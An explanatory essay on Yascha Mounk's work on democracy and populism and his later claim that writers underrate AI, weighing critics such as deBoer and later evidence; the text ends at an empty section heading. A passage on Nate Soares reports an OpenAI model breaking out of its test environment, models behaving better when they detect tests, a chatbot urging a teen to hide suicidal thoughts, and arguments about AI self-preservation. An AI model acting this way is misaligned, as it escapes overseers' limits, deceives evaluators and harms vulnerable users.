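# Yascha Mounk on AI's Political Consequences and the Underestimation of AI Progress

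## Who Yascha Mounk is and what he argued about democracy before AI

Yascha Mounk is a political scientist and writer known for his work on populism and the crisis of liberal democracy, which combines elected government with protected individual rights. Since 2025 he has also argued that writers and academics underrate what artificial intelligence can do, and that its effects on skilled work threaten the middle class that democracy depends on. Much of this argument draws on ideas about stalled incomes, lost status and new technology that he developed earlier while studying the rise of politicians such as Donald Trump and Viktor Orbán.

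Mounk was born in Germany to Polish parents and has a BA in history from Trinity College, Cambridge, and a PhD in government from Harvard. In *Sticks and Stones*, he told the interviewer McDermon that as an undergraduate he read political thought "from Plato to Nietzsche", including many thinkers whose values few people now share. In 2018 he was a lecturer at Harvard and executive director of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. His publisher, Penguin Random House, now lists him as Professor of the Practice of International Affairs at Johns Hopkins University, founder of the magazine *Persuasion* and host of the podcast *The Good Fight*. He also writes a weekly column on Substack.

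His five books include *The Age of Responsibility* (2017), which is on the subject of his doctoral dissertation and criticises welfare policies that make help conditional on good behaviour. *The People vs. Democracy* (2018) made him known as a theorist of populism. In *The Great Experiment* (2022) he asked whether a democracy can be both ethnically diverse and equal, and in *The Identity Trap* (2023) he wrote about the identity politics of the left.

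### How liberal rights and popular rule come apart

*The People vs. Democracy* rests on a distinction between the two parts of "liberal democracy". The liberal part is individual freedom, which means people may say what they like, worship or not, and offend a president without going to prison. This requires a separation of powers and independent courts. The democratic part is that public policy follows what the population wants. "Liberal" here does not mean left-wing, and Mounk told the physicist Sean Carroll in a 2018 podcast interview that Ronald Reagan and Barack Obama were both liberals in this sense.

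Mounk thinks that a country can lose either element while keeping the other, at least for a time. Rights without democracy, which he also calls undemocratic liberalism, arises when voters lose control over decisions. Independent agencies, central banks, courts and international treaties settle more and more questions, while lobbying and campaign money make legislatures less responsive on the rest. According to the New Statesman (2018), his example was the European Union's imposition of austerity on southern Europe. He does not regard any of this as a plot. A legislature cannot vote every day on how to keep a power plant safe, and a serious climate policy needs nearly 200 countries to coordinate, which will leave ordinary citizens feeling that they have little say. He told Carroll that he found this the hardest part of the problem, because expertise and popular control really do conflict here.

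Populists respond by offering democracy without rights, or illiberal democracy. Mounk defines a populist as someone who claims that the existing elite is corrupt and that he alone speaks for the people, so that whoever disagrees with him is illegitimate. Populists also make big promises, and when these fail, they blame the opposition, the press and the judges, and try to strip them of their independence. Elections continue, but the government controls the main television channels and keeps the strongest opposition candidates off the ballot. By then democracy is eroding too, because voters can no longer remove the people in charge. Mounk saw Hungary moving quickly in this direction. He put the chance of liberal democracy collapsing in the United States below 50 per cent, probably well below, but argued that the size of the loss justified alarm.

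### Stalled living standards and conflict over identity

Mounk attributes the growth of populism to stagnating living standards, social media, and the slow change of countries with one dominant ethnic group into multi-ethnic ones.

Mounk's economic argument compares generations. He writes in the book that the living standard of the median American household doubled between 1935 and 1960 and doubled again by 1985, but has been roughly flat since. He draws on work by the economist Raj Chetty and his team, who compared people's household income at thirty with their parents' at the same age. More than nine in ten Americans born in 1940 did better than their parents, compared with only about half of those born in 1980. Mounk thinks voters who never much liked politicians gave them the benefit of the doubt while life kept improving, and that this goodwill then ran out.

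Mounk himself reports that Trump's supporters in 2016 were not especially poor, which is awkward for any such account. In Gallup data on 125,000 American adults, Jonathan Rothwell and Pablo Diego-Rosell found a mean household income of nearly $82,000 among people who viewed Trump favourably and a little over $77,000 among those who viewed him unfavourably. Mounk answers that fear of decline matters more than present hardship. He cites Jed Kolko's finding that people in highly routine jobs, which employers can more easily automate or move abroad, were much more likely to vote for Trump. He also cites Ben Delsman, who found that 21 of the 22 states most exposed to automation voted for Trump, while all 15 of the least exposed voted for Hillary Clinton. Comparisons between states are weak evidence about anyone's motives, since states with many routine jobs also differ from the rest in education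 and much else. Still, Mounk's emphasis on fear rather than hardship is important for what he later wrote about AI, because on this account a technology can upset politics before many people have lost their jobs to it.

Mounk's argument about identity is also about people losing status. People in most European countries long thought of national membership as a matter of descent. The United States and Canada were always diverse, but had a steep racial and religious hierarchy. Mounk asked Carroll to picture an Italian in 1970, neither rich nor talented, who could at least feel superior to an Albanian immigrant. A generation later, the immigrant's child may be his boss or his member of parliament. Mounk considers this progress and thinks the resentment it causes was predictable. He argues that no country has yet built a democracy that is both multi-ethnic and truly equal, so nobody knows how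 hard it will be.

Thomas Carothers, a scholar of democracy at the Carnegie Endowment, reviewed the book for the Washington Post in *How Inequality, Immigration and Modern Media Are Undermining Democracy* (2018). He found the book's treatment of populism comprehensive but objected that Mounk neglected other sources of democratic weakness and offered few practical remedies.

### Why social media helped outsiders

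By the spring of 2013, Mounk was teaching a Harvard course called "Democracy in the Digital Age", and most of his students still thought of social media as a force for liberation. His own account, in *The People vs. Democracy*, is a history of who could reach a mass audience and how much it cost.

The printing press first let one person address thousands at once, if they had the capital and access to a press. Over the next five centuries this one-to-many communication became faster and cheaper, until by 1992 a television network could show an event to billions of people as it happened. But there were still few broadcasters, and anyone without a great deal of money had to persuade them to give them airtime. The World Wide Web removed the cost of publishing, but unknown people still had trouble being found. Their websites were as easy to open as that of the New York Times, but almost nobody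 knew they existed. Social networks such as Facebook and Twitter addressed this problem by letting readers repost a message to their own contacts. A person with few connections can now reach a huge audience within minutes if enough people find the message worth passing on. Mounk calls this many-to-many communication.

Broadcasters and newspaper editors thereby lost most of their power as gatekeepers. They could still refuse to carry a lie or a racist tirade, but that no longer kept it from the public. Mounk's example is Trump's 2016 campaign. Trump wrote directly to millions of followers, and the television networks could then either ignore what everyone was talking about or repeat it at length to criticise it, and they mostly repeated it.

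Mounk explains the underlying mechanism using a study of rural Africa by Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach, who found that political violence rose in areas where mobile phone coverage arrived. Government troops already had landlines and army radios, so their commanders could check that distant soldiers were doing their job and could coordinate units in battle. Rebels had nothing comparable until they got phones. The phones closed a gap between insiders and outsiders rather than favouring extremists as such. Mounk thinks social media did the same in American and European politics, where a newcomer once needed a party organisation and large sums of money to find and mobilise supporters.

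The theory explains how outsiders gained from social media in two cases that people usually treat as opposites: protesters used it against dictators in the Arab Spring, and populists used it against the establishment in democracies. It also implies that populists become vulnerable to the same tools once they hold office. But Mounk concedes that the African study is an analogy, since basic phones differ from Twitter and a remote region with a weak state differs from Michigan. A smaller gap also does not by itself explain why the outsiders who benefited were so often populists rather than earnest reformers, so Mounk adds that populists will say anything to get elected and that a one-sentence answer spreads better than a three-sentence one. In an April 2018 essay, *Can Liberal Democracy Survive Social Media?*, he credited Twitter and Facebook with giving courageous reformers a voice but warned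 that they also helped "the hucksters of hatred and the merchants of mendacity."

In *The Identity Trap*, Mounk argues that social media, which had let populists bypass political gatekeepers, also carried left-wing ideas out of universities. He calls these ideas about race, gender and sexual orientation the "identity synthesis" and traces them to postmodernism, postcolonialism and critical race theory. In an interview with the free-speech organisation FIRE, *'The Identity Trap' by Yascha Mounk*, he said the second part of the book explains how they went from dominating universities to influencing mainstream institutions. According to the Washington Examiner's review, *Yascha Mounk patiently explains that what's wrong with identity politics is everything*, his account of that spread begins on Tumblr, where users turned academic vocabulary into memes and oversimplified it.

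### The dispute over falling support for democracy

Before the 2018 book, Mounk drew much attention from political scientists with two articles written with Roberto Stefan Foa, a principal investigator of the World Values Survey, which uses the same questions in many countries. Most scholars then believed that citizens of rich democracies had lost faith in particular governments but remained loyal to democracy. Foa and Mounk (2016), in *The Democratic Disconnect*, argued that this loyalty was declining too.

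Their best-known figure comes from a question about how important it is to respondents to live in a country with a democratic government, on a scale from 1 to 10. Foa and Mounk counted only those who chose 10, and described them as people who find democracy "essential". In the United States 72 per cent of those born before the Second World War did so, against about 30 per cent of those born since 1980. In the Netherlands the figures were 55 per cent and about a third. Other questions pointed the same way:

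| View, among US respondents | 1995 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Favour a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections | 24% | 32% |
| Favour having experts, not government, make decisions | 36% | 49% |

The share of Americans who approved of army rule rose from one in sixteen to one in six over a similar period. In their second article, Foa and Mounk (2017) showed that the generational gap on the "essential" question also appeared in Britain, Sweden, Australia and New Zealand.

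Other researchers soon objected. Erik Voeten of Georgetown University examined the survey data more systematically and found no overall trend against democracy in established Western democracies. The largest effect he reported in *No, people really aren't turning away from democracy* (2016) was that people born in the 1990s were about three percentage points more favourable to a strong leader than people born in the 1960s. Ronald Inglehart, a senior researcher on political values, accepted that support had eroded, but in *The Danger of Deconsolidation* (2016) he attributed this largely to conditions in the United States at the time.

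Pippa Norris of Harvard accused Foa and Mounk of exaggerating the gaps through their choice of countries and treatment of the data. Norris (2017), in *Online Exchange on "Democratic Deconsolidation"*, compared average scores in 24 rich democracies instead of the share of people giving top marks. Asked whether a democratic system is a good or bad way to run the country, younger cohorts were significantly less approving in 12 of the 24, including the United States and Britain. Results from the 1-to-10 question supported Foa and Mounk more strongly, with a significant decline in 18 countries. Norris also doubted that the differences were generational, since young people may grow more attached to democracy as they age. She pointed out that older voters disproportionately supported populists in the United States and much of Europe.

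Foa and Mounk's "essential" group excludes respondents who answered 9 as well as those who answered 1, so the fall from 72 to 30 per cent cannot show how many young Americans had become indifferent to democracy and how many had merely become less emphatic. Norris's averages suggest that the counting rule did not create the decline, at least on this question, but it does make the decline look dramatic. The political scientist Milan Svolik raised a more basic question in Democracy Paradox's *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), which is whether asking people to rate democracy on such a scale is a good way to learn how much they care about it.

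Foa and Mounk replied in the same exchange that their critics had conceded the main point. The prevailing theory held that democracy, once secure in a country, stays secure, and they argued that this needed revision if support was falling in even half of the supposedly safe democracies. They added that in most countries young people had turned critical of democracy faster than the old, but acknowledged that the available surveys could not rule out a temporary dip after the financial crisis. Their reply is a fair answer to anyone who thought established democracies were beyond danger. It does not support the impression many readers got from the 72 and 30 per cent figures, that a whole generation across the West was giving up on democracy. Later research on Western Europe has not found robust evidence of a general decline.

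### The turn to AI

By 2025 Mounk was writing about AI. In an essay that year, *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, he argued against those who dismiss the technology, but admitted that he found it hard to act on his own view of its importance. "Most articles we publish in Persuasion don't touch on AI," he wrote, and those that did often attracted little attention. His next book, on the collapse of skilled work, is due on 18 May 2027.

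## Why Mounk thinks commentators underestimate AI

*The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, which Mounk published in the summer of 2025, begins by comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, a comparison he calls conservative. Some upheavals take everyone by surprise, but people in early nineteenth-century Manchester could see what the spinning jenny and the steam engine were already doing. Mounk thinks anyone who has used a current chatbot is in much the same position. He is astonished that so many writers treat AI as one topic among many when it might end toil and material scarcity, or bring mass poverty, war or even human extinction.

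Mounk's main example is a New Yorker essay by Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" and wrote that she had never used ChatGPT. He compares her to a nineteenth-century priest who denounces the railways and is proud of never having ridden on one. There was plenty of press coverage of AI, so his complaint must be about its quality. The New Yorker alone ran more than a dozen essays on generative AI and its dangers between April and July, according to Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle*. The magazine also published James Somers's "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking", which Newport discusses in *When it Comes to AI*. The essayist Freddie deBoer saw the opposite bias in the press. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, a long reply to Mounk and others, he complained that the New York Times had devoted a special issue of its magazine to AI without any real scepticism.

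Mounk attacks what he calls "AI denialism". He applies the term to articles that dismiss AI as incompetent, call it mere pattern-matching, or expect it to have little effect on the economy.

### Whether AI can do the work

Mounk considers the claim that AI is incompetent the purest form of denial, because anyone can check it by using a chatbot. He wrote that AI now rivalled "all but the most gifted humans" in most fields. His list of its abilities includes translation, chess, poetry, teaching, coding, illustration, medical diagnosis and turning a technical paper into a podcast. He conceded that when he asks a chatbot to find a quotation he half remembers and it cannot, it tends to invent a perfect one.

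DeBoer replied that almost nobody claims AI can do nothing. His own objection is that AI makes unpredictable errors. When he misremembered the contestants on an old television show, ChatGPT confidently confirmed his mistake. He argues that if a system sometimes does this, a person has to check everything it produces, which removes much of the saving. In medicine or stock trading, he thinks even rare errors of this kind are too great a risk. He also accused Mounk of arguing by assertion, since nobody had properly tested at scale whether AI teaches well.

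The best available check on Mounk's claim is a test of whole jobs, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), published a few months after his essay. It measured how often AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects.

His claim went well beyond the evidence, and his list of abilities suggests why. Summarising a paper or suggesting a diagnosis takes a single exchange, and the user has already framed the problem. A freelance project takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Even Nate Soares told Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that current systems failed when people asked them to manage an employee or run a company.

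Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3 per cent on the same index for Claude Fable 5.2, a sixteenfold rise in the best score in thirteen months. It gives about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* cites a similar trend from the research group METR, which measures coding tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. By that measure, the longest task an AI could complete alone rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and six hours in 2025.

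Mounk was therefore wrong about what AI could do in 2025, at least for paid work, but right that his opponents were underestimating how much it would improve. DeBoer had described a plausible, but not certain, future in which chatbots level off as useful office tools. These results count heavily against that prediction, but less against his point about checking, because a client whose agent succeeds on 41 of 100 projects still has to find out which ones succeeded.

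### What the stochastic parrot was meant to show

A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave such models a lasting nickname, "stochastic parrots", in their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. The paper claimed that a model strings words together according to how they combined in its training data, without reference to their meaning, and that human readers supply the meaning.

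Most of the paper was about the risks of ever larger models. The risks Bender (2025) lists in lecture slides include environmental damage, financial cost, prejudice in poorly documented training data, and synthetic text that misleads people. News reports linked Google's dismissal of Gebru and Mitchell to the company's alarm about the paper.

Mounk treats "stochastic parrot" as a claim that chatbots are not truly intelligent and so need not impress anyone. Some writers do make roughly that claim. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* criticises Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in The Atlantic that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Bender and Mitchell, who co-wrote the original paper, are less suitable targets. Salvaggio (2026), in a close reading of the original passage, notes that both published updates in 2026. In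 *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) explains that the framing was meant to name a logical error, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent machine must be intelligent. Someone can accept that this is an error and still expect AI to transform the world.

Mounk accepts that models work by prediction, but his first reply is that their effects do not depend on how they work. If a chatbot does in a moment what used to take skilled people weeks, the world will change whether or not the chatbot understands anything. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that AI is unimportant because it works by prediction. DeBoer responds that the parrot critique is true whatever models can do, and that it has consequences, because a system that mimics reasoning is hard to interpret or hold to account. He may be right, but his point is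 about how far people should trust these systems, which is a separate question from how much they will change the world.

Mounk's second reply is that human thought may also rest on pattern-matching. He offers little evidence for this in the essay, and he admits that nobody understands the mind well. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* develops the idea with the example of a child who hears a teacher say "three plus three is". The child can reliably predict the next word only by learning to add, so learning to predict can produce an ability, such as arithmetic, that is more than prediction. Bender discusses the retort that people might be parrots too as a form of dehumanisation, which is a moral objection and does not settle whether brains learn by prediction.

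### Chess and the missing picture of the world

Mounk illustrates the second reply with chess. When Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he was shaken that it had declined a tempting tactical gain, because that choice seemed to him to need human intuition. Deep Blue had made it by calculating enormous numbers of possible continuations. Mounk writes that language models instead use a "vast database of past chess games" to guess the move that feels right, which makes them more like Kasparov than Deep Blue was.

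The contrast in method is broadly correct, but the word "database" is misleading because a language model does not look up old games. Training adjusts a huge number of numerical settings until the model's predictions improve, and whatever it learned from the games is spread across those settings. A system that only looked up past games could not handle a new position. Mounk's wording therefore overstates how much the model repeats its training data. He gave a better description when he spoke to Soares a few months later.

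He also wrote that today's chatbots "vastly outperform Deep Blue". This was false of chess, and deBoer pointed out that ChatGPT had just lost badly to a 1970s Atari console. By the time of the Soares interview, Mounk was crediting victories over humans at chess and Go to specialised AI systems. One of those systems, AlphaZero, would have suited his argument better. DeepMind introduced it in 2017. It learned by playing against itself, and it combined a learned estimate of which moves were promising with a search through their consequences.

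Some readers who commented on the essay argued, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus long has, that a language model has no stable picture of the world that builds up over time and limits what it can sensibly say. This would explain both the invented quotations and the poor chess, since a player has to keep track of where the pieces are. Mounk does not answer this deeper objection in his essay. He treats the invented quotations as an isolated failing and does not ask what causes them.

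Soares offered part of an answer in the interview. A nurse recording what happened after a patient received epinephrine only has to look at the patient, but a model predicting the nurse's next word would do better if it had learned what epinephrine does. Soares admitted that the model might sometimes predict well enough from other nurses' notes. He also explained that companies now train models in further stages, rewarding answers that people like and chains of written reasoning that solve hard problems. *against llm reductionism* cites empirical evidence that models can learn general algorithms and represent the world in ways similar to ours. So the claim that models have no picture of the world at all looks wrong. It is much more plausible that their picture is patchy and unreliable, which fits the errors deBoer complains about.

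DeBoer went further and wrote that language models do not reason, because there is no mental space in which reasoning could occur. Recent mathematics makes this very hard to defend. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, add that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. In six papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. One such space is enough to refute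 the conjecture. GeekRadar (December 2026), in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One can still define "reasoning" as something only a conscious mind does, but then saying that models cannot reason does not predict which problems they will fail to solve.

### Turning points and the word "denialist"

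DeBoer's broadest argument is that people have always tended to believe they live at the turning point of history, and have nearly always been wrong. This argument does not depend on what models can do. His examples include the Xhosa girl whose prophecy led her people to slaughter their cattle, and the scientists who expected the Human Genome Project to transform human life. He thinks the safest bet is that tomorrow will be much like today. Cars and electric light visibly changed whole towns, and he asks AI enthusiasts to show him anything comparable.

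Mounk's essay, whose subtitle divides history into a pre-AI and a post-AI era, does not address people's tendency to believe that their own generation will fight the final battle. He discussed this tendency, which he called "chronocentricity", in a later conversation with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Mounk acknowledged that every age has had its prophets of doom and that people enjoy believing this about their own generation, but he thought that nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI really are more powerful than anything in nearly all of human history.

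I find deBoer's argument useful as a reason to demand evidence but weak as a forecast. Someone could have made it just as persuasively in Manchester in 1810. His demand to see actual changes is fairer, and in 2025 it was hard to meet.

Others object to the word "denialist" itself. In *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (Mind Matters, 2026), Richard Stevens argues that denialism means rejecting established facts, and that calling critics denialists prejudices readers against them before hearing their case. He was criticizing an article by the technologist Louis Rosenberg, who used the term without naming any denialists. Mounk does better, because he names Tolentino and gives reasons against each position. The word suits someone who says chatbots cannot write working code, but not an economist who doubts that AI will raise productivity much, because the size of that effect is not yet established.

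Both sides also speculate about motive, which does not help to settle what AI can do. Mounk told Soares that there was "a lot of cope" among people who did not want to face what AI could do. May, in *why smart people make weak arguments*, suggests that intellectuals fear for their status as the skills they have monopolised become cheap, which is close to Mounk's own older explanation of populism. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, similarly complains that the political left has persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once. DeBoer, in turn, accused Mounk of longing for deliverance from ordinary life. He also speculated that Mounk had language models do much of his writing. Mounk called this libellous, and deBoer added a note accepting that Mounk does not.

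### How far Mounk follows the case for catastrophe

Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that an AI better than the best human at every mental task would most likely kill everyone. Soares reasons that engineers make AI by running a process that tunes trillions of numbers, not by writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot tell from the result why the system acts as it does. He argues that training on hard problems favours persistence, gathering resources and getting round obstacles, including people trying to switch the system off. In his view, whatever the system ends up pursuing will be only loosely related to its training, just as evolution gave people a need for energy-rich food and they went on to invent ice cream.

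Mounk found much of this compelling, especially the point that intelligence can be turned to almost any purpose, but he resisted the claim about motives. Soares described a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to steal a file from a server that the testers had forgotten to start. The model broke out of the test environment, started the server and got the file. Soares saw this as an early sign of a system that acts as if it wants things. Mounk thought the model might simply have followed its instructions in an unexpected way. He compared it to an exercise in a Harvard computing course, where students instruct literal-minded assistants to make a peanut butter sandwich, with comical results.

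Mounk and Soares disagreed in the same way about a chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to hide suicidal thoughts from their parents. Mounk argued that its makers wanted it both to please users and to obey safety rules, and that these aims had conflicted, as they can for a welfare official. Soares replied that the model had given this advice even though it would call such advice wrong if asked. Mounk's explanation seems simpler to me in both cases, but it is not very reassuring, because a highly capable system that pursues badly specified instructions could do enormous harm without having any desires of its own.

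Mounk also asked why people could not intervene once an AI began to misbehave, since engineers are watching AI, whereas no creator was watching when humans became intelligent. Soares said that companies were already seeing warning signs and carrying on, and that some models now detect tests and behave better during them. He thinks humanity can still shut the technology down, but that this gets harder as powerful chips spread.

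In the later conversation with Mallaby, Mounk said that Soares seemed too pessimistic about annihilation and, strangely, too optimistic that public policy could prevent it. He asked why people who fear AI keep building it. Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, replied that the leading laboratories began with safety in mind. DeepMind's scientific founders met at a safety lecture, OpenAI's founders hoped to be more responsible than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. He saw this as a larger version of people's ordinary willingness to accept risk in return for progress.

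Mallaby once believed that machines would have no motive to dominate people, since they did not evolve to survive, until the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton persuaded him otherwise. Hinton told him that humans react too slowly to stop a cyberattack on an AI system, so its owners will let it defend itself, which will give it something like an instinct for self-preservation. This argument answers Mounk's doubts better than the ice cream analogy does, because the dangerous drive it describes comes directly from what people asked the AI to do.

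Mounk pointed out that models anyone can download and run are cheap and let users keep sensitive material private. Mallaby called these models "ridiculously dangerous" because nobody can withdraw them once an attacker has a copy. When hackers used Claude and ChatGPT against Mexican electoral records, the companies could cut off the hackers' access because the models ran on company servers.

Many Americans assume that China would never cooperate on such limits, and Mounk wondered whether "AI safety" there mostly meant political obedience. Mallaby, who had just spent eight days in China, said the researchers he met were worried about systems acting against their users. Mounk thinks shutting AI down is neither feasible nor desirable, given what it could do for medicine and science. He also doubts that anyone yet knows which rules would control the danger and preserve the benefits.

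### Water use and whether models think

In *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem*, published on 5 December, Mounk (2026) discusses AI's water use, which he says is often the first worry that people outside the field raise. Some feel guilty about the water that each chatbot question uses. Others conclude that AI will run out of water before it can transform the world. This conclusion resembles the denialism described in his 2025 essay, since it too gives people a reason not to think about what AI might do.

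Masley, an independent writer on AI and data centres, says that asking ChatGPT a question that requires a web search takes about as much energy as running a microwave for a second. By his estimate, a person would have to send between 200 and 1,000 prompts a day to raise their carbon emissions by one per cent, and probably thousands to raise their water footprint as much. He adds that most of AI's environmental impact now comes from agents working on complicated tasks, so the figures for a single question understate what heavy users consume.

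National totals partly support him on water. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts direct consumption by all US data centres at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, or a little over 50 gallons per American, and projects 60 to 110 billion by 2030. Generating their electricity consumed far more, by one estimate about 211 billion gallons in 2023. Two-thirds of the data centres built since 2022 are in areas already short of water. Lorica (2026), in *Water, Noise, Power*, concludes that water is not a national crisis but can be a real constraint locally. A town beside a planned data centre therefore has a reasonable complaint that Masley's comparison with a microwave does not answer. These numbers give little support to the idea that water shortages will stop AI altogether.

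Mounk and Masley also discussed whether language models really think. Masley had already argued that they do in his 2026 essay, *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*. He distinguishes felt experience from the sharing of information across many parts of a mind at once. He argues that thinking requires at most this sharing of information, which a machine could have without feeling anything. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), maintains that AI does not think or reason as humans do and that researchers need better ways to measure what it does. She and Masley may disagree less than they seem to, since he does not claim that models have minds like ours.

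## Jobs, the middle class and the future of democracy

The remaining form of AI denialism that Mounk describes is the belief that AI will matter little to the economy. He concedes more to this view than to the others. By the summer of 2025, neither the mass loss of office jobs that some observers had predicted nor the promised productivity gains had happened. Some distinguished economists expected hardly any effect on jobs for the foreseeable future. Others thought AI companies would never earn enough to cover the growing cost of training their models.

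Mounk begins his reply with the dot-com crash of 2000. Many useless companies had been absurdly overvalued, yet 25 years later the Nasdaq stock index was four times higher than before the crash, and digital technology had transformed the economy. This shows that investors can overpay for a technology that turns out to be important. Someone who only thinks OpenAI is overvalued could still be right, since a company can fail while its invention spreads.

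He then argues that a technology as general as AI raises productivity only after firms reorganise around it. His example is medicine, where he cites studies in which AI matched the most skilled doctors at interpreting test results and diagnosing vague symptoms. Medical practice has still changed little, he says, because regulation is strict and doctors have every incentive to avoid being replaced. Mounk expects this resistance to last for a surprisingly long time before it gives way.

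Mounk thinks manual workers are also at risk. He expects companies to mass-produce robots relatively soon that combine physical dexterity with a chatbot's mental abilities, which would threaten office and manual jobs at the same time. Many economists respond that new jobs have always replaced old ones. For example, there are fewer coal miners now but many more yoga teachers. Mounk accepts that this pattern has always held so far, but he compares its defenders to Thomas Malthus, whose theory of population growth fitted history up to the time he wrote and failed afterwards. The analogy shows that a long-standing pattern can end, but it does not show that this one will, and Mounk calls the question open.

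### Programmers and art historians

Mounk also wrote that computer programmers had become more likely to be unemployed than recent graduates in art history or philosophy. The claim matches figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for graduates aged 22 to 27. Hyperallergic's *Are Art History Majors More In Demand Than Computer Scientists?* gives unemployment rates of 3 per cent for art history and 6.1 per cent for computer science. *These Are the College Majors With the Lowest Unemployment Rates* (Shibu, 2025) reports a rate of 3.2 per cent for philosophy and higher earnings for computer science graduates.

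These figures classify people by degree, not occupation, and come from a 2023 survey with few respondents in each subject. The survey's estimate for computer engineering was 7.5 per cent, but the Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* calculates that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 11 per cent. Art history had some of the highest unemployment of any subject as recently as 2022, and small samples easily produce such reversals. About 90 per cent of young computing graduates had a job in 2023, well above the level in the decade before the pandemic. Mounk's evidence was too weak to support such a confident claim.

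Better evidence has since lent his view some support. Skinner, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, reports that unemployment among recent computer science graduates was 7 per cent in 2024. More importantly, economists affiliated with the US Census Bureau linked graduation records to people's jobs and earnings in *Graduating into Disruption* (2026). They sorted degree subjects into ten groups by how much of their graduates' usual work AI could do. Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering ranked among the most exposed, and nursing and education among the least.

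After ChatGPT appeared, the group of graduates most exposed to AI became five percentage points less likely to find work straight away, and their initial earnings fell by 13 per cent. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that economists compared the earnings loss to that of graduating into a large recession. About half of it came from lower pay in the industries that normally hire these graduates, and the rest from a shift into lower-paid sectors such as restaurants and retail. But Hill (2026) points out in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that the group's earnings were already weakening before ChatGPT and technology firms had begun to correct their earlier hiring. He concludes that AI is probably adding to the damage, but nobody can yet say how much.

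### Whether delay gives people time to adapt

Some of Mounk's opponents agree with him that AI will spread slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to bring about large changes. They distinguish inventing better AI models from developing useful products and from diffusion, the spread of those products through society. Laboratories may improve their models very quickly, but firms still have to change how they work.

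Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors did little for productivity. The gains came once factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Early use of AI was similarly shallow. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

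The two sides disagree about what happens during the delay. Mounk thinks that in medicine, rules and professional self-interest obstruct a technology that already works. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the delay is spent discovering where the technology does not work. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health-records company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which in testing was a strong clue to the answer. Hospitals and regulators are using the delay to learn if failures like this cause it, but it does little to prepare anyone for what follows if doctors are only protecting their salaries.

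Narayanan and Kapoor also expect jobs to change as AI spreads, because when automation makes a task cheap, people move to tasks that machines do not yet perform. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it, much as factory workers now monitor machines that replaced manual labour. They think firms will pay for this work because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using.

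In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, a conversation with the MIT labour economist, Mounk gave a reason to doubt this. He had visited an Amazon warehouse where robots bring goods to human workers. When lint catches in a robot's wheels, someone has to go in and remove it, wearing a vest that makes all the surrounding robots stop. Mounk inferred that handing work between machines and people can be so disruptive that firms will remove people even from tasks they do slightly better than machines. But his example is also evidence against that inference, because Amazon still needs someone to remove the lint.

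*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual arrival does not make AI continuous with past technologies. That is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on slowness alone, since they also expect people to move into supervising AI. The steep rise in Remote Labor Index scores does not refute them, because they allow for rapid progress in what models can do. Fast adoption would be stronger evidence against them. Dodini and Smith report in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* that two-thirds of Texas firms in a May 2026 survey used AI, up from 40 per cent two years earlier. But a firm counts as a user even if AI does very little of its work. It is still unknown whether supervising AI will employ as many people, at similar pay, as the work AI replaces.

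### The argument of The Dispensable Human

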